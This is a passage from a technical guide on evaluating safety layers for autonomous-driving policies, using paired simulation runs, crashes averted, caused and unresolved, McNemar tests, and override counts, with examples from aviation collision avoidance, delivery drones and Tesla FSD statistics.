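This is part of what the layer does, so the evaluator shouldn't try to remove it. If sudden braking makes the following driver swerve into the next lane and the tested car ends up in the resulting collision, the layer caused that crash, and it should count in the total. But this limits what a single pair of runs can show. Suppose the layer brakes once at step 5 and the car crashes at step 35, while the unshielded run finishes safely. The braking may have led to the crash only by rearranging the traffic, and a slightly different rearrangement would have been harmless. Averaged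 over many scenarios, the comparison still measures the layer's total effect.

Replayed traffic avoids this drift because it is the same in both arms, but it cannot react when the layer brakes. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 25 m/s, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed, and the layer brakes at 4 m/s² for three seconds. If the follower is a recording that holds its speed, the gap shrinks by 18 metres. The follower is then 2 metres away and closing at 12 m/s, so it hits the tested car about a sixth of a second later. A follower that reacts after one second and brakes equally hard for three seconds closes only 12 metres of the gap and ends up 8 metres behind, without a crash.

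Replay can also make the unshielded policy look safer than it is. If a recorded driver slowed down to let the original car merge, the replayed vehicle slows down at that moment whatever the tested policy does. A policy that forces its way in may look safe without the layer, even though a real driver might not have made room.

Repeating the comparison with replayed traffic is worthwhile even if the main one uses traffic that reacts, because a layer that shows an advantage with only one kind of traffic needs further investigation.

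Bulat and colleagues have a sensible way to check that traffic matched the intended test before the tested car disturbed it. In their left-turn scenarios, they measure the gaps between oncoming cars only until the tested car enters the oncoming lane. They use these gaps instead of the programmed ones because congestion stretched some of the short gaps. An evaluator of a safety layer could similarly compare traffic in the runs with and without the layer, up to the first override.

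### Checking the test harness

Matched runs provide a simple check on the test harness, the code that sets up the scenarios, runs them and records the results. The two runs must have identical positions, speeds and proposed actions at every step until the first override, because the layer has changed nothing before then.

The evaluator can compare the two logs to find the first step where they differ. If they differ before the first override, something other than the layer's decisions has changed. The simulator may have kept information from the previous episode, or the layer may have drawn a number from the random sequence that the traffic uses. The layer may also have been so slow that the simulator advanced before it finished. If the layer also runs in the unshielded arm without overriding actions, the first action it flags there should come at the same step as the first override in the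 shielded arm.

Pairs without any overrides are especially useful for measuring noise, because the two runs should match throughout. Suppose 120 of 200 pairs have no overrides, and in 6 of those 120 one run crashes while the other doesn't. The layer never replaced an action, so noise in the simulator or harness changed the outcome in 5% of the 120 pairs. At that rate, we would expect noise alone to cause about four differences in the 80 pairs with overrides. The true number is probably higher, since those drives contain more close encounters, where a tiny change can decide whether two cars touch.

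This noise is best measured before the main evaluation by running a few dozen scenarios twice without the layer. If the harness works correctly, the two sets of logs will be identical.

### When the simulator does not repeat itself

Some simulators fail this check even when the harness is sound. Bulat and colleagues reported in November 2026 that they ran one CARLA scenario five times with the same seed, including twice from an identical command. They got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. Someone who ran that scenario once with a safety layer and once without could have mistaken the 21.5-point gap for the layer's effect.

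The runs matched exactly until the first collision, which happened at the same point each time. The physics engine then diverged, so what followed, including any further contacts and the distance completed, did not repeat. This is less worrying for crash counts than for driving scores. However, this was a single scenario and other setups may diverge earlier, so each evaluator needs to run the check on their own setup.

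The same researchers also tested a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's robotics simulator. In their check, the simulation repeated bit for bit, so any variation between repeated runs came from the policy's random choices. They used only one version of the simulator, on one type of graphics processor.

If a simulator gives different results when the same scenario is repeated, the evaluator should run each scenario several times in both arms, with and without the layer, and compare crash rates for each scenario. The example below has three scenarios and five runs per arm.

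| Scenario | Crashes without the layer | Crashes with the layer | Change in crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car cuts in | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | −100 points |
| Merge in dense traffic | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 |
| Lorry ahead slows down | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +20 points |

On average, the crash rate falls by about 27 percentage points. The merge shows why one run per arm would not be enough. Suppose the layer makes no difference there and the crash chance is 40% in both arms. If the runs vary independently, a single pair would still appear to show a prevented crash 24% of the time and a caused crash another 24% of the time.

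The 15 runs in each arm still cover only three scenarios. Five runs of the same cut-in share most of their conditions, and they would be identical if neither the simulator nor the policy had any randomness. Treating the 15 runs as separate tests would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. When calculating uncertainty, the evaluator should group all the runs of a scenario, from both arms. Once there are enough repeats to see how much the outcomes vary, limited computing time is usually better spent on more scenarios than on more repeats.

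In a related method, Bulat and colleagues run each scenario variant with three traffic seeds, treat every run as a random draw, and calculate most of their intervals by resampling the runs within each variant. That suits their aim of describing how each driving program behaves as one feature of the scene, such as the width of a gap, changes. Measuring what a safety layer adds also requires keeping the two arms paired by scenario. The next section explains how to analyse those pairs.

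### The same fault on the road

On real roads, nobody can replay a drive with the system under test turned off, so the choice of baseline matters even more. One example is the public dispute over Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver watches and takes over when necessary. It is a whole driving system rather than a safety layer, but the claim about it is also that there are fewer crashes with it than without it.

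Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* gives Tesla's October 2026 figures for North America. A collision counts as major if an airbag or another restraint device deployed.

| Type of driving | Miles per major collision | Advantage of the supervised system |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised system on | 6,006,200 | |
| Tesla driven manually, with active safety features | 2,031,221 | 3.0 times |
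| Older Tesla driven manually, without those features | 845,915 | 7.1 times |
| Estimated US average | 660,164 | 9.1 times |

The headline figure is nine times fewer major collisions than the US average, but the advantage is three times when the baseline is manually driven Teslas with automatic emergency braking and collision warnings still working. That baseline is more relevant to a Tesla owner deciding whether to switch the system on, who would otherwise drive the same car manually. Tesla calls this comparison the most direct and statistically valid one.

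Earlier figures show an even larger drop. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the vehicle-safety researcher Koopman (2025) pointed out that the system's advantage on highways was 5.9 times against the national average but only 1.8 times against manually driven Teslas with active safety. In *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) found a similar drop on non-highway roads, from about 7 times to 1.7.

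The national average differs from Tesla's fleet in at least two ways unrelated to the supervised system. First, Teslas are newer: heise online's *Tesla FSD* puts their age at 4.1 years, compared with 12.8 years for US cars in general. Second, the crashes are defined differently. According to Reuters' *Tesla’s AI trainers reveal major gaps in its self-driving tech*, Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of which are too mild to set off an airbag. Reuters calculated that this mismatch alone inflated the claimed advantage threefold, although federal figures for airbag crashes were available. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers it consulted called the statistics misleading marketing.

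Tesla defends its national estimate as a rough comparison with other cars on the road. It says it chose the tow-away figures because they came closest in severity to its own major collisions, and that the assumptions could make the estimate too high or too low. The comparison may be reasonable for describing how often Teslas crash relative to other cars, but it can't show how many crashes the supervised system prevents.

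Manually driven Teslas are a much better baseline, but still not a matched one, because drivers choose when to use the system. Suppose manual driving has one major collision per 5 million miles on highways and one per million miles elsewhere, and the system changes neither rate. If highways account for 65% of the miles with the system on and 35% of manual miles, there are 0.48 major collisions per million miles with the system on and 0.72 with manual driving. A system with no effect would then look 1.5 times as safe as manual driving.

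Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of evidence for European regulators, deals with part of this problem by comparing the system with manually driven Teslas separately on each class of road. It finds 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with the system, but it does not adjust for weather, time of day or traffic density, and it states that the results are not causal estimates. Koopman adds that the system may switch off in sun glare, leaving human drivers to take over in conditions that are also dangerous for them. He thinks a fair comparison could find the system either safer or more dangerous than manual driving.

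More local comparisons remove some of the differences. techAU's *Driving with FSD enabled is definitively safer* (2026) reports Tesla's figures for Australia and New Zealand, where cars using the system had 40% fewer collisions per kilometre than manually driven Teslas with active safety. In a comparison across five EU countries, Tesla counted both kinds of driving only from the date each country approved the system, according to zecar (2026), so the markets and months match, though the drivers and trips may not. Other European evidence was weaker. The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* describes a comparison between cars driven by Tesla's professional engineers and cars driven by ordinary owners.

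There is also a dispute about which arm a crash belongs to. Tesla attributes a crash to the system if it was active at any time in the last five seconds before impact. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine that choice, noting that NHTSA's own reporting rule uses 30 seconds (Senator Markey's office, 2026). If the system steers into a dangerous position and the driver takes over eight seconds before impact, Tesla's method doesn't count the crash against the system and may count it against manual driving. Matched simulations avoid this problem because the evaluator assigns each run to an arm before it starts.

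A road test could do the same by randomizing whether the system is available in each car each week. The analysis would then count every crash according to that assignment, even if the driver had taken over or never switched the system on. Tesla's customers drove 9.48 billion miles with the system in the 12 months covered by the October figures, so a small part of that driving would be enough for a useful trial.

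## Separating crashes averted, caused and left unresolved

A randomized road test would produce two crash rates, one with the safety layer and one without it. Matched simulation runs every starting state both ways, so the evaluator can also compare the two outcomes for each state. Each pair of runs falls into one of four cells, depending on whether each run ended in a crash.

| | Crash with the layer | No crash with the layer |
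|---|---|---|
| Crash without the layer | Unresolved (u) | Averted (a) |
| No crash without the layer | Caused (c) | Safe both ways |

The policy crashes a + u times without the layer and c + u times with it. The risk ratio divides crashes with the layer by crashes without it:

risk ratio = (c + u) / (a + u).

A ratio below 1 means the layer prevented more crashes than it caused. If the unshielded policy never crashed, the ratio is undefined, although the layer may have caused crashes.

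### What two totals hide

Suppose a policy crashes in 80 of 1,000 episodes without a safety layer and in 20 of the same 1,000 with one. The risk ratio is 0.25, and all three layers below would produce it.

| | Averted | Caused | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 60 | 0 | 20 |
| Layer B | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Layer C | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Layer A caused no crashes but failed to prevent 20, so its designers might make it act earlier or brake harder. Layer C prevented every crash that the policy would have had but caused 20 in drives that would have ended safely. Making it brake harder could easily make things worse. If a report gives only the totals, 80 and 20, the designers can't tell which problem they have.

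The evaluator also needs to check the individual pairs in each cell. Suppose the unshielded car hits a vehicle that cuts in at step 8. With the layer, the car brakes in time, but a lorry hits it from behind at step 12. Both runs crashed, so the pair counts as unresolved, even though the layer averted one crash and caused another. Recording the time of each crash and the other vehicle involved reveals such cases. If the outcomes differ in a pair without any overrides, the evaluator should report that pair separately as noise.

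### How a layer causes a crash

The most obvious way a safety layer can cause a crash is by braking in front of a close follower. In the earlier example, a follower 20 metres behind at 25 m/s, with a one-second reaction time, avoided a crash because the braking lasted only three seconds. If both cars instead brake equally hard to a standstill, the gap shrinks by 25 metres and the follower hits the car in front. The layer caused that crash if it braked for a threat the policy would have avoided anyway.

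Followers are often close enough for this to matter. Laughter (2026), in *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk*, analysed 745,540 frames of car-following on a Chinese expressway and calculated what would happen if the car in front suddenly braked at 6 m/s² and the follower kept its current motion for one second before braking equally hard. The two cars would have collided in 14.7% of the frames.

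A simulator may not reproduce these collisions. Laughter found that highway-env's default following vehicles never hit a braking leader, so an evaluation that uses them could miss every such crash, however abruptly the layer brakes. Giving the followers a realistic reaction delay would be a sensible extra test.

A layer can also cause a crash by blocking an escape. A car at 30 m/s that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 75 metres to stop. Suppose a stationary lorry is 70 metres ahead and the policy proposes to move into the left lane, where another car is coming up behind. The gap is just large enough for the lane change but smaller than the layer requires, so the layer blocks the move and brakes. The car hits the lorry at almost 8 m/s, when it would have gone round it without the layer.

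Real cars show the first of these effects. *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems* (Cicchino, 2017) compared police-reported crashes in 22 US states for the same car models with and without these systems. Cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, but other vehicles ran into them from behind 20% more often. A simpler system that braked only at low speeds, without warning the driver, reduced these two kinds of crash by 43% and 12% respectively, so automatic braking need not make cars more likely to be hit from behind.

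Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026) give the clearest example with a learned policy in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*. Their policy plans a path from front-camera images, and a separate rule-based module slows the car along that path when it detects an obstacle too close ahead. They ran the policy with and without the module on the same 150 scenes in AlpaSim. In the first set of runs, the module reduced the number of scenes with an at-fault collision from 35 to 12. Nine of those 12 scenes also had an at-fault collision without the module, so 26 were averted, 3 were caused and 9 were left unresolved, giving a risk ratio of 0.34 (12/35).

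The result is weaker when rear-end collisions are included. The number of scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25, and in 11 of the 35 scenes that originally had an at-fault collision, a rear-end collision replaced it. The module therefore prevented any collision in at most 15 of the 26 scenes where it appeared to have done so. If no scene had both kinds of collision, the number of scenes with any collision fell from 50 to 37, a risk ratio of 0.74.

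Hiratsuka and colleagues point out that they tuned the braking thresholds on the same 150 scenes, so the benefit may be smaller elsewhere. Results also varied somewhat between repeated runs, which could explain some of the three new at-fault collisions. But results were similar in a second set of runs, where at-fault scenes fell from 33 to 10 and scenes in which the car was rear-ended rose from 15 to 23.

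### Unresolved and induced collisions in aviation

Aviation researchers have separated these outcomes for decades in tests of systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They usually count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and call those a system causes "induced". *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the risk ratio as an internationally accepted safety metric.

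*ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004), a history written for the European air-traffic organisation Eurocontrol, traces the ratio to the first safety studies of these systems, which the US research organisation MITRE began publishing in 1983. MITRE estimated that if all aircraft reported their altitude, a collision avoidance system would reduce near-collisions to 5.3% of their previous number. Near-collisions induced by the system itself made up 1.8 percentage points of that figure. In 1989 an international panel set separate upper limits for unresolved and induced collisions. It effectively dropped them in 1993, on the grounds that the results depended on how each airspace was managed as well as on the system. Carpenter says the systems never met those limits.

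The 1993 panel estimated that out of 100 critical near misses, the system would typically resolve 93 and leave 7 unresolved, and it would induce 4 new ones. Later European work was less optimistic. For an equipped aircraft meeting an unequipped one, it found a risk ratio of 0.229, of which 0.137 came from induced collisions. The system prevented far more collisions than it caused, but it was responsible for about 60% of the collisions that still occurred.

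Finding induced collisions requires a baseline for each encounter. Drumm (1996) used the "planned encounter", the encounter as it would have unfolded without the system. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), which simulates pilots who spot and avoid each other, notes that some induced near-collisions are normal when aircraft change course, but a large number may mean that the avoidance logic creates a hazard under particular conditions.

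One such condition is the presence of a third aircraft. *TCAS Multiple Threat Encounter Analysis* (Billingsley, Espindle and Griffith, 2009) simulated encounters between two aircraft and then added a third.

| Near-collisions | One other aircraft | Two other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | 39,711 | 39,327 |
| Unresolved | 316 | 700 |
| Induced | 203 | 1,055 |

The number of near-collisions resolved fell by only 1%, while the number induced rose fivefold. In one example, the system's instruction to descend avoided the first aircraft but brought the plane too close to the second. Billingsley and colleagues counted near-collisions with each aircraft separately, so this encounter added one to the resolved count and one to the induced count. Counting whole encounters would have made it a single unresolved case. Cars usually have several other vehicles nearby, so an evaluator should expect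 similar knock-on conflicts on a busy motorway and test for them.

### The same layer on a safer policy

Carpenter makes another point that applies directly to driving. A layer can cause a crash only in an episode that would otherwise have been safe, so improving the policy reduces the number of crashes the layer can avert but not the number it causes.

Suppose a layer averts 80% of the crashes a policy would have had and causes a crash in 0.2% of the episodes that would have been safe. The table shows the expected results for two policies over 10,000 episodes.

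| | Weak policy | Good policy |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes without the layer | 800 | 20 |
| Averted | 640 | 16 |
| Unresolved | 160 | 4 |
| Caused | about 18 | about 20 |
| Crashes with the layer | about 178 | about 24 |
| Risk ratio | 0.22 | 1.2 |

The layer is very useful with the weak policy and slightly harmful with the good one. A risk ratio therefore applies only to a particular combination of layer, policy and traffic, and developers who retrain the policy need to measure the ratio again. Reporting caused crashes as a share of the episodes that were safe without the layer, 0.2% in this example, also helps because it gives early warning of what may happen as the policy improves.

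### Two avoidance rules for a delivery drone

The fullest published example of the four-cell table comes from Amazon's drone-delivery business. Its method applies to cars, but its collision figures don't, because they are for aircraft that follow a planned route instead of a learned policy.

In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) simulated 10,000 encounters between a drone and a helicopter, small plane, ultralight or hot-air balloon. They ran each encounter once without avoidance and once with an avoidance rule, keeping the other aircraft's path and the drone's planned route the same. When its software raised an alert, the drone moved up to 30 metres to one side, above or below, flew parallel to its route and returned about 20 seconds later. For most aircraft, a collision meant entering a cylinder around the drone, 7 metres in radius and 7 metres high.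 For balloons, it meant coming within 17.5 metres.

The study compared two rules for choosing which way to steer. Under the point rule, the aircraft steers directly away from the spot where the software predicts the other aircraft will pass. The plane rule accounts for cameras measuring direction well but distance badly. Errors in distance scatter the predicted positions across a geometric plane that contains both aircraft's directions of travel, so the aircraft steers at right angles to that plane.

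| | Point rule | Plane rule |
|---|---|---|
| Averted | 947 | 955 |
| Caused | 48 | 9 |
| Unresolved | 33 | 25 |
| Safe both ways | 8,972 | 9,011 |
| Collisions without avoidance | 980 | 980 |
| Collisions with avoidance | 81 | 34 |
| Risk ratio | 8.27% | 3.47% |

The two rules differ mainly in the collisions they caused. Both averted about 97% of the collisions, so comparing only averted collisions would show almost no difference. The plane rule caused 39 fewer collisions than the point rule, which accounts for most of the 47-collision difference in their totals. Under the point rule, the avoidance manoeuvre caused most of the remaining collisions.

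The overall ratios also depend heavily on balloons, as the results for each type of aircraft show.

| Other aircraft | Encounters | Collisions without avoidance | Risk ratio, point rule | Risk ratio, plane rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 1,339 | 566 | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Small plane | 2,679 | 118 | 18.64% | 10.17% |
| Helicopter | 4,585 | 234 | 16.24% | 6.84% |
| Ultralight | 1,397 | 62 | 32.26% | 8.06% |

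Balloons made up 13% of the encounters but 58% of the collisions without avoidance, and both rules averted all but one of those. Without balloons, the risk ratios would be 19.3% for the point rule and 8.0% for the plane rule, more than twice the ratios for all encounters. Callari and colleagues did not weight the encounters by how often each type occurs in real airspace, so they recommend using the separate ratios for airspace with a different mix. Many easy stationary obstacles could lower the overall risk ratio in a driving evaluation in the same way, so it should also give a ratio for each kind of scenario.

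The ranking of the two rules also changed when the researchers halved the vertical room from 30 to 15 metres and left the sideways room unchanged. The point rule then had a risk ratio of 8.8% and the plane rule 12.7%. The plane rule usually chose to climb or descend, so it lost half of its movement in most encounters, while the point rule spread its choices more evenly. Similarly, a driving layer that usually changes lanes to escape might outperform a braking layer on a four-lane road but do worse than it on a two-lane road.

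### McNemar's exact test

An evaluator who finds more averted than caused crashes can use McNemar's exact test, the standard test for matched pairs, to check how easily chance could produce that difference. The test uses only the pairs whose two outcomes differ. It excludes unresolved crashes and drives that were safe both with and without the layer, because they are equally compatible with a layer that helps and one that harms.

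The test starts from the assumption that the layer has no overall effect on the crash rate. Each pair with differing outcomes is then equally likely to be an averted or a caused crash, like a fair coin toss. Write n = a + c for the number of these pairs and m for the smaller of a and c. The chance that n tosses give m or fewer heads is

[C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k pairs out of n. Doubling this gives the two-sided p-value, which allows for a surprising result in either direction. If a and c are equal, the p-value is 1.

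With five averted crashes and none caused, the p-value is 2 × 1/32 = 0.0625. A sixth averted crash lowers it to 2 × 1/64 = 0.031, so an evaluator needs at least six averted crashes to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the layer causes one crash, the evaluator needs eight averted, since seven against one gives 2 × (1 + 8)/256 = 0.070 and eight against one gives 0.039. If it causes two, the evaluator needs ten.

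Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, argue that the exact test is too cautious. They calculated that, at a nominal error rate of 5%, it would wrongly find an effect only 2.0% of the time on average across 9,595 situations with 10 to 100 pairs. They recommend the mid-p test, which subtracts the probability of the observed result from the exact test's two-sided p-value. For five averted and none caused, that gives 0.0625 − 1/32 = 0.031, so five would be enough. The mid-p test's error rate averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5% in those situations. Either test is reasonable, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results, since five averted and none caused is significant at the 5% level only under the mid-p test.

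The test works equally well for comparing two layers. In the drone study, 56 encounters ended in a collision only with the point rule and 9 only with the plane rule, which gives a p-value of 2.0 × 10⁻⁹. The plane rule also did better in each category of small planes, helicopters and ultralights. Given the later reversal, these results are very strong evidence about flights with 30 metres of room in every direction, but they are not evidence about flights with less room.

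A low p-value does not correct for flaws in a comparison. The emergency-braking result of 26 averted at-fault collisions against 3 caused has an exact p-value of about 0.000015, but the calculation doesn't account for thresholds tuned on the test scenes or outcomes outside the chosen definition of a crash. When Hiratsuka and colleagues applied the same kind of test to their overall driving score, averaged over two runs per scene, the braking module improved the score in 41 scenes and worsened it in 28, with a p-value of 0.15.

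The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so repeated runs of one scenario can't count as separate pairs. The p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect or show that the number of caused crashes is acceptable. Layers A, B and C from the earlier example would all pass the test easily, including the one that caused 20 crashes. A later section covers how many episodes to plan for.

### How much precision pairing adds

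For each pair, let D be 1 if the layer averted a crash, −1 if it caused one, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is the reduction in the crash rate. If a, c and u now stand for shares of all pairs instead of counts, the variance of D is

a + c − (a − c)².

If the two arms used unrelated episodes, the variance of the difference would instead be the sum of the two separate variances:

(a + u)(1 − a − u) + (c + u)(1 − c − u).

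Layer B averted a crash in 7% of episodes, caused one in 1% and left one unresolved in 1%. The crash rate is therefore 8% without the layer and 2% with it. The variance of the difference is 0.08 − 0.0036 = 0.0764 with paired episodes and 0.0736 + 0.0196 = 0.0932 with unpaired ones, so pairing reduces it by about 18%. Over 1,000 episodes per arm, pairing lowers the standard error of the six-point reduction only from 0.97 to 0.87 percentage points.

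This is a much smaller reduction than the two thirds in the earlier example, where the crash rates were 6% and 3% and every crash with the layer was an unresolved one. Pairing adds precision only when the two runs tend to crash in the same episodes, and a layer that prevents most crashes leaves few such episodes. For layer A, which has the same totals but caused no crashes, pairing reduces the variance by 39%. For layer C, which left no crashes unresolved, pairing increases the variance by about 3%.

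When a safety layer is effective, pairing helps more by exposing the crashes the layer caused than by reducing variance. In the drone study, pairing reduced the variance by only about 5% when either rule was compared with no avoidance. Without pairing, the researchers would have had only the collision totals of 980, 81 and 34, and could not have known that the point rule caused 48 of its 81 collisions.

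Pairing adds more precision when an evaluator compares two layers, because both tend to fail in the same difficult episodes. Of the 34 encounters in which the plane rule failed, the point rule also failed in 25. Comparing the rules on the same encounters reduced the variance of the difference between them by about 43%. Testing each rule on a separate set of encounters would have taken roughly 17,600 flights per rule to match the precision of these 10,000.

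## Counting overrides and finding out what they prevented

Showing that a safety layer prevented a crash requires running the same episode twice, once with the layer and once without it as a baseline. Counting the layer's overrides requires only one run, either on a real road or in a simulator. Override counts show how often and where the layer acts, but they mislead readers who treat every override as a prevented crash.

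### What to count

An evaluator can count overrides in four ways:

- overridden steps, the time steps at which the vehicle executed something other than what the policy proposed;
- override events, where an unbroken run of overridden steps in one traffic conflict counts once;
- episodes with any override;
- the size of the correction, such as the extra braking in m/s² or the change in steering angle.

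Suppose a policy drives 100 highway-env episodes of 40 steps each, and the safety layer overrides 50 of the 4,000 steps. In one episode, the car comes up behind a slow lorry at step 3, with both neighbouring lanes full. The policy proposes FASTER at every step from 3 to 40, and the layer executes IDLE instead, which accounts for 38 of the overrides. The other 12 come from six brief cut-ins in six other episodes.

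| Count | Total | Share from the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| Overridden steps | 50 of 4,000 | 76% |
| Override events | 7 | 14% |
| Episodes with any override | 7 of 100 | 14% |

If the developers retrained the policy to propose IDLE after two steps behind the lorry, the number of overridden steps would fall from 50 to 14, and the car would drive exactly as before.

Counting events avoids this problem but needs a rule about gaps. A layer may release control for a single step and then take it back, which splits one conflict into two events, so the evaluator should decide beforehand how long a gap must be to separate two events. The method in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (Guan and Li, 2026) largely avoids this question. Once it starts correcting the policy, it continues until the car is back in a state that the policy can handle alone, so each period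 of correction counts as one event.

The size of the correction matters most for projection. One layer might change the steering by a tenth of a degree at a third of all steps, while another brakes fully at 1% of steps. The first overrides the policy 33 times as often but interferes far less.

Leaving out one kind of correction can also distort a comparison. *Driving-Policy Adaptive Safeguard for Autonomous Vehicles Using Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2020) tested two safeguards on the same policy, each over 15,000 simulated motorway drives. Both could brake or change lanes. The paper's proposed safeguard had 3.9 hard brakes per 1,000 km, 96% fewer than the other's 95.5. But it also started about 340 lane changes in total, compared with about 6 for the other. With lane changes included, it had 51.0 interventions per 1,000 km, only 47% fewer than the other's 96.3.

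In another comparison, both safeguards could only brake, and the researchers measured interventions by the rate of hard braking. The new safeguard's rate was 37% lower. However, the older one always braked hard, while the new one could also brake lightly or coast, which this measure omits. Some of the difference may therefore reflect gentler interventions rather than fewer. The study included no drives without a safeguard, so it doesn't show how many crashes either one prevented.

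Every count also needs a denominator. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) applies the formula given earlier for crashes per episode to false interventions. With a 0.5% chance at each step, at least one false intervention occurs in 18% of 40-step episodes and 87% of 400-step episodes. The formula assumes that interventions are spread evenly, which overrides rarely are. In the lorry example, the layer overrode 1.25% of steps. Spread evenly, those overrides would have affected about 40% of episodes, but they affected 7%. Reporting both the share of steps and the share of episodes reveals this clustering.

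### Counting under masking

A masking layer leaves no overrides in the log, so the evaluator has to record what the policy would have chosen from the full list of actions.

To count overrides for a policy that always takes its highest-ranked action, the evaluator ranks all the actions before applying the mask. Suppose the mask removes LANE_LEFT at 300 steps, but the policy ranks LANE_LEFT first at only 12 of them. The layer changed the policy's action at those 12 steps, so counting every use of the mask would overstate its influence by a factor of 25. If the policy instead picks actions at random from learned probabilities, the evaluator can add up the probability it gave to forbidden actions at each step. A 10% probability at each of 300 steps gives 30 expected overrides.

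This works less well for a policy that trained with the mask on. The policy never tried actions in states where the mask blocked them, so it was never penalized for them, and its ranking of them may mean very little. A high override count could then come from rankings that training never adjusted.

### Why an override is not an averted crash

An override prevents nothing if the policy was about to correct itself, as may have happened with the 40 blocked actions in the first section. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) defines an intervention as unnecessary if the original policy would have reached a safe ending without it, and treats such interventions as false alarms, or Type I errors. The paper is about text generation, but the definition also works well for driving. Guan and Li make a similar distinction between states. A policy's feasible set contains every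 state from which it will stay safe indefinitely on its own, so any correction inside that set is unnecessary.

Even a very good layer will make needless overrides, because it has to act before the outcome is certain. Suppose it steps in as soon as the chance of a crash reaches 20%, and its estimate of that chance is exactly right. About 80 of every 100 interventions will be needless, and nobody could tell in advance which ones. Waiting until a crash was almost certain would reduce the needless overrides but leave little time to brake. A large share of needless overrides is therefore not a fault in itself, and whether it is acceptable depends on how much harm each one does.

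Overrides also change the states that follow. In the lorry example, holding the speed left the car behind the lorry, where the policy proposed FASTER again. An override can also put the car somewhere the policy rarely went during training, where it proposes worse actions, triggering more overrides. A crash ends the episode, so the layer can avert at most one crash per episode, however many times it overrides the policy. The number of episodes with any override is therefore an upper limit on averted crashes. In the example, the 50 overrides can have averted at most seven crashes.

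A high override count may come from a poor policy, a strict layer or heavy traffic. If a policy usually follows 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead, a layer that requires 1.4 seconds will hardly ever override it, while one that requires 1.6 seconds will override it at most steps in traffic. The count can go from almost nothing to thousands without any change in the policy's driving ability. To find the cause of a rise, the evaluator has to hold two of these factors fixed and vary the third. Comparing layers at equal override rates, covered under driving performance, controls for differences in strictness.

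### An intersection test that reports both figures

In *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee*, Park, Sung and Ahn (2026) report both the crashes that occurred without their filter and the cases in which it intervened. Readers can use these results to work out how many interventions prevented a crash.

The test uses a four-way crossing with no traffic lights. The vehicles follow fixed paths, and a learned controller sets all their accelerations. At each step, the filter calculates where the controller's action would lead and samples 757 possible continuations from there. If any continuation avoids a collision, the filter lets the action through. If none does, it executes the next action from a safe sequence it stored earlier.

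The researchers ran 100 cases with three vehicles, 100 with four and 100 with five. There were no collisions when the filter was on, so it averted every crash that would have happened without it and caused none. It must have intervened in each of those cases, since otherwise the runs with and without it would have been the same. The last column below gives the result of McNemar's exact test, described in the previous section.

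| Vehicles | Crashes without the filter | Cases with an intervention | Share of those that would have crashed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 50% | 0.125 |
| 4 | 12 | 21 | 57% | 0.0005 |
| 5 | 15 | 38 | 39% | 0.00006 |

With five vehicles instead of four, the filter intervened in 81% more cases but averted only 25% more crashes. Counting only the interventions would have made it seem almost twice as useful.

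With three vehicles, 96 cases were safe without the filter, and it intervened needlessly in 4 of them. The figures were 9 of 88 with four vehicles and 23 of 85 with five, so the false-alarm rate rose from 4% to 27%. This rate is the better guide to how the filter would behave with a good controller, because most cases would then be safe without it.

In 36 of the 300 cases, the filter intervened although the controller alone would have finished safely. In principle, a filter of this kind should almost never do this, since it acts only when it finds no safe continuation. But at the first intervention in each of these cases, the controller's own continuation was safe, and the sampling presumably missed it. A likely reason for the increase with five vehicles is that a sample has to get every vehicle's acceleration right at once.

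The filter's guarantee allows for such misses. When the filter intervenes, a new sample is guaranteed, with very high confidence, to have at most a 10% chance of being safe. Park and colleagues acknowledge that this depends on how the filter draws its samples, so it isn't an absolute measure of how restrictive the filter is.

They also checked individual interventions in a simpler test, with one robot among obstacles. They placed the robot at every point on a fine grid and, wherever the filter intervened, drew another 100,000 continuations. With 379 samples per decision, the filter intervened at 4,717 points, and at most 1.4% of the new continuations from any one point were safe. With 7,569 samples, it intervened at 4,549 points, and the maximum fell below 0.1%. Taking twenty times as many samples removed less than 4% of the interventions.

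This check tests whether a safe way out existed, but not whether the policy would have taken it. If the car could still have swerved around an obstacle but its policy would have driven straight on, the override was useful.

The intersection results are good evidence that the filter prevents collisions when it controls every vehicle. The tests included no human drivers, who might run into a car that brakes unexpectedly. The intervention figures give the number of cases in which the filter took control, but not whether it did so for one step or for most of the crossing.

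### Logging the layer's verdicts without acting on them

One way to judge overrides is to log the actions the safety layer flags in unshielded runs, where it cannot intervene, and compare them with how each episode ended.

Suppose the policy crashes in 60 of 1,000 episodes, and the layer flags at least one action in 150 episodes, 57 of which end in a crash. The layer flags 95% of the crashes but also raises a false alarm in 93 of the 940 safe episodes. The three crashes without a flag are worth examining first, because the layer would not have prevented them.

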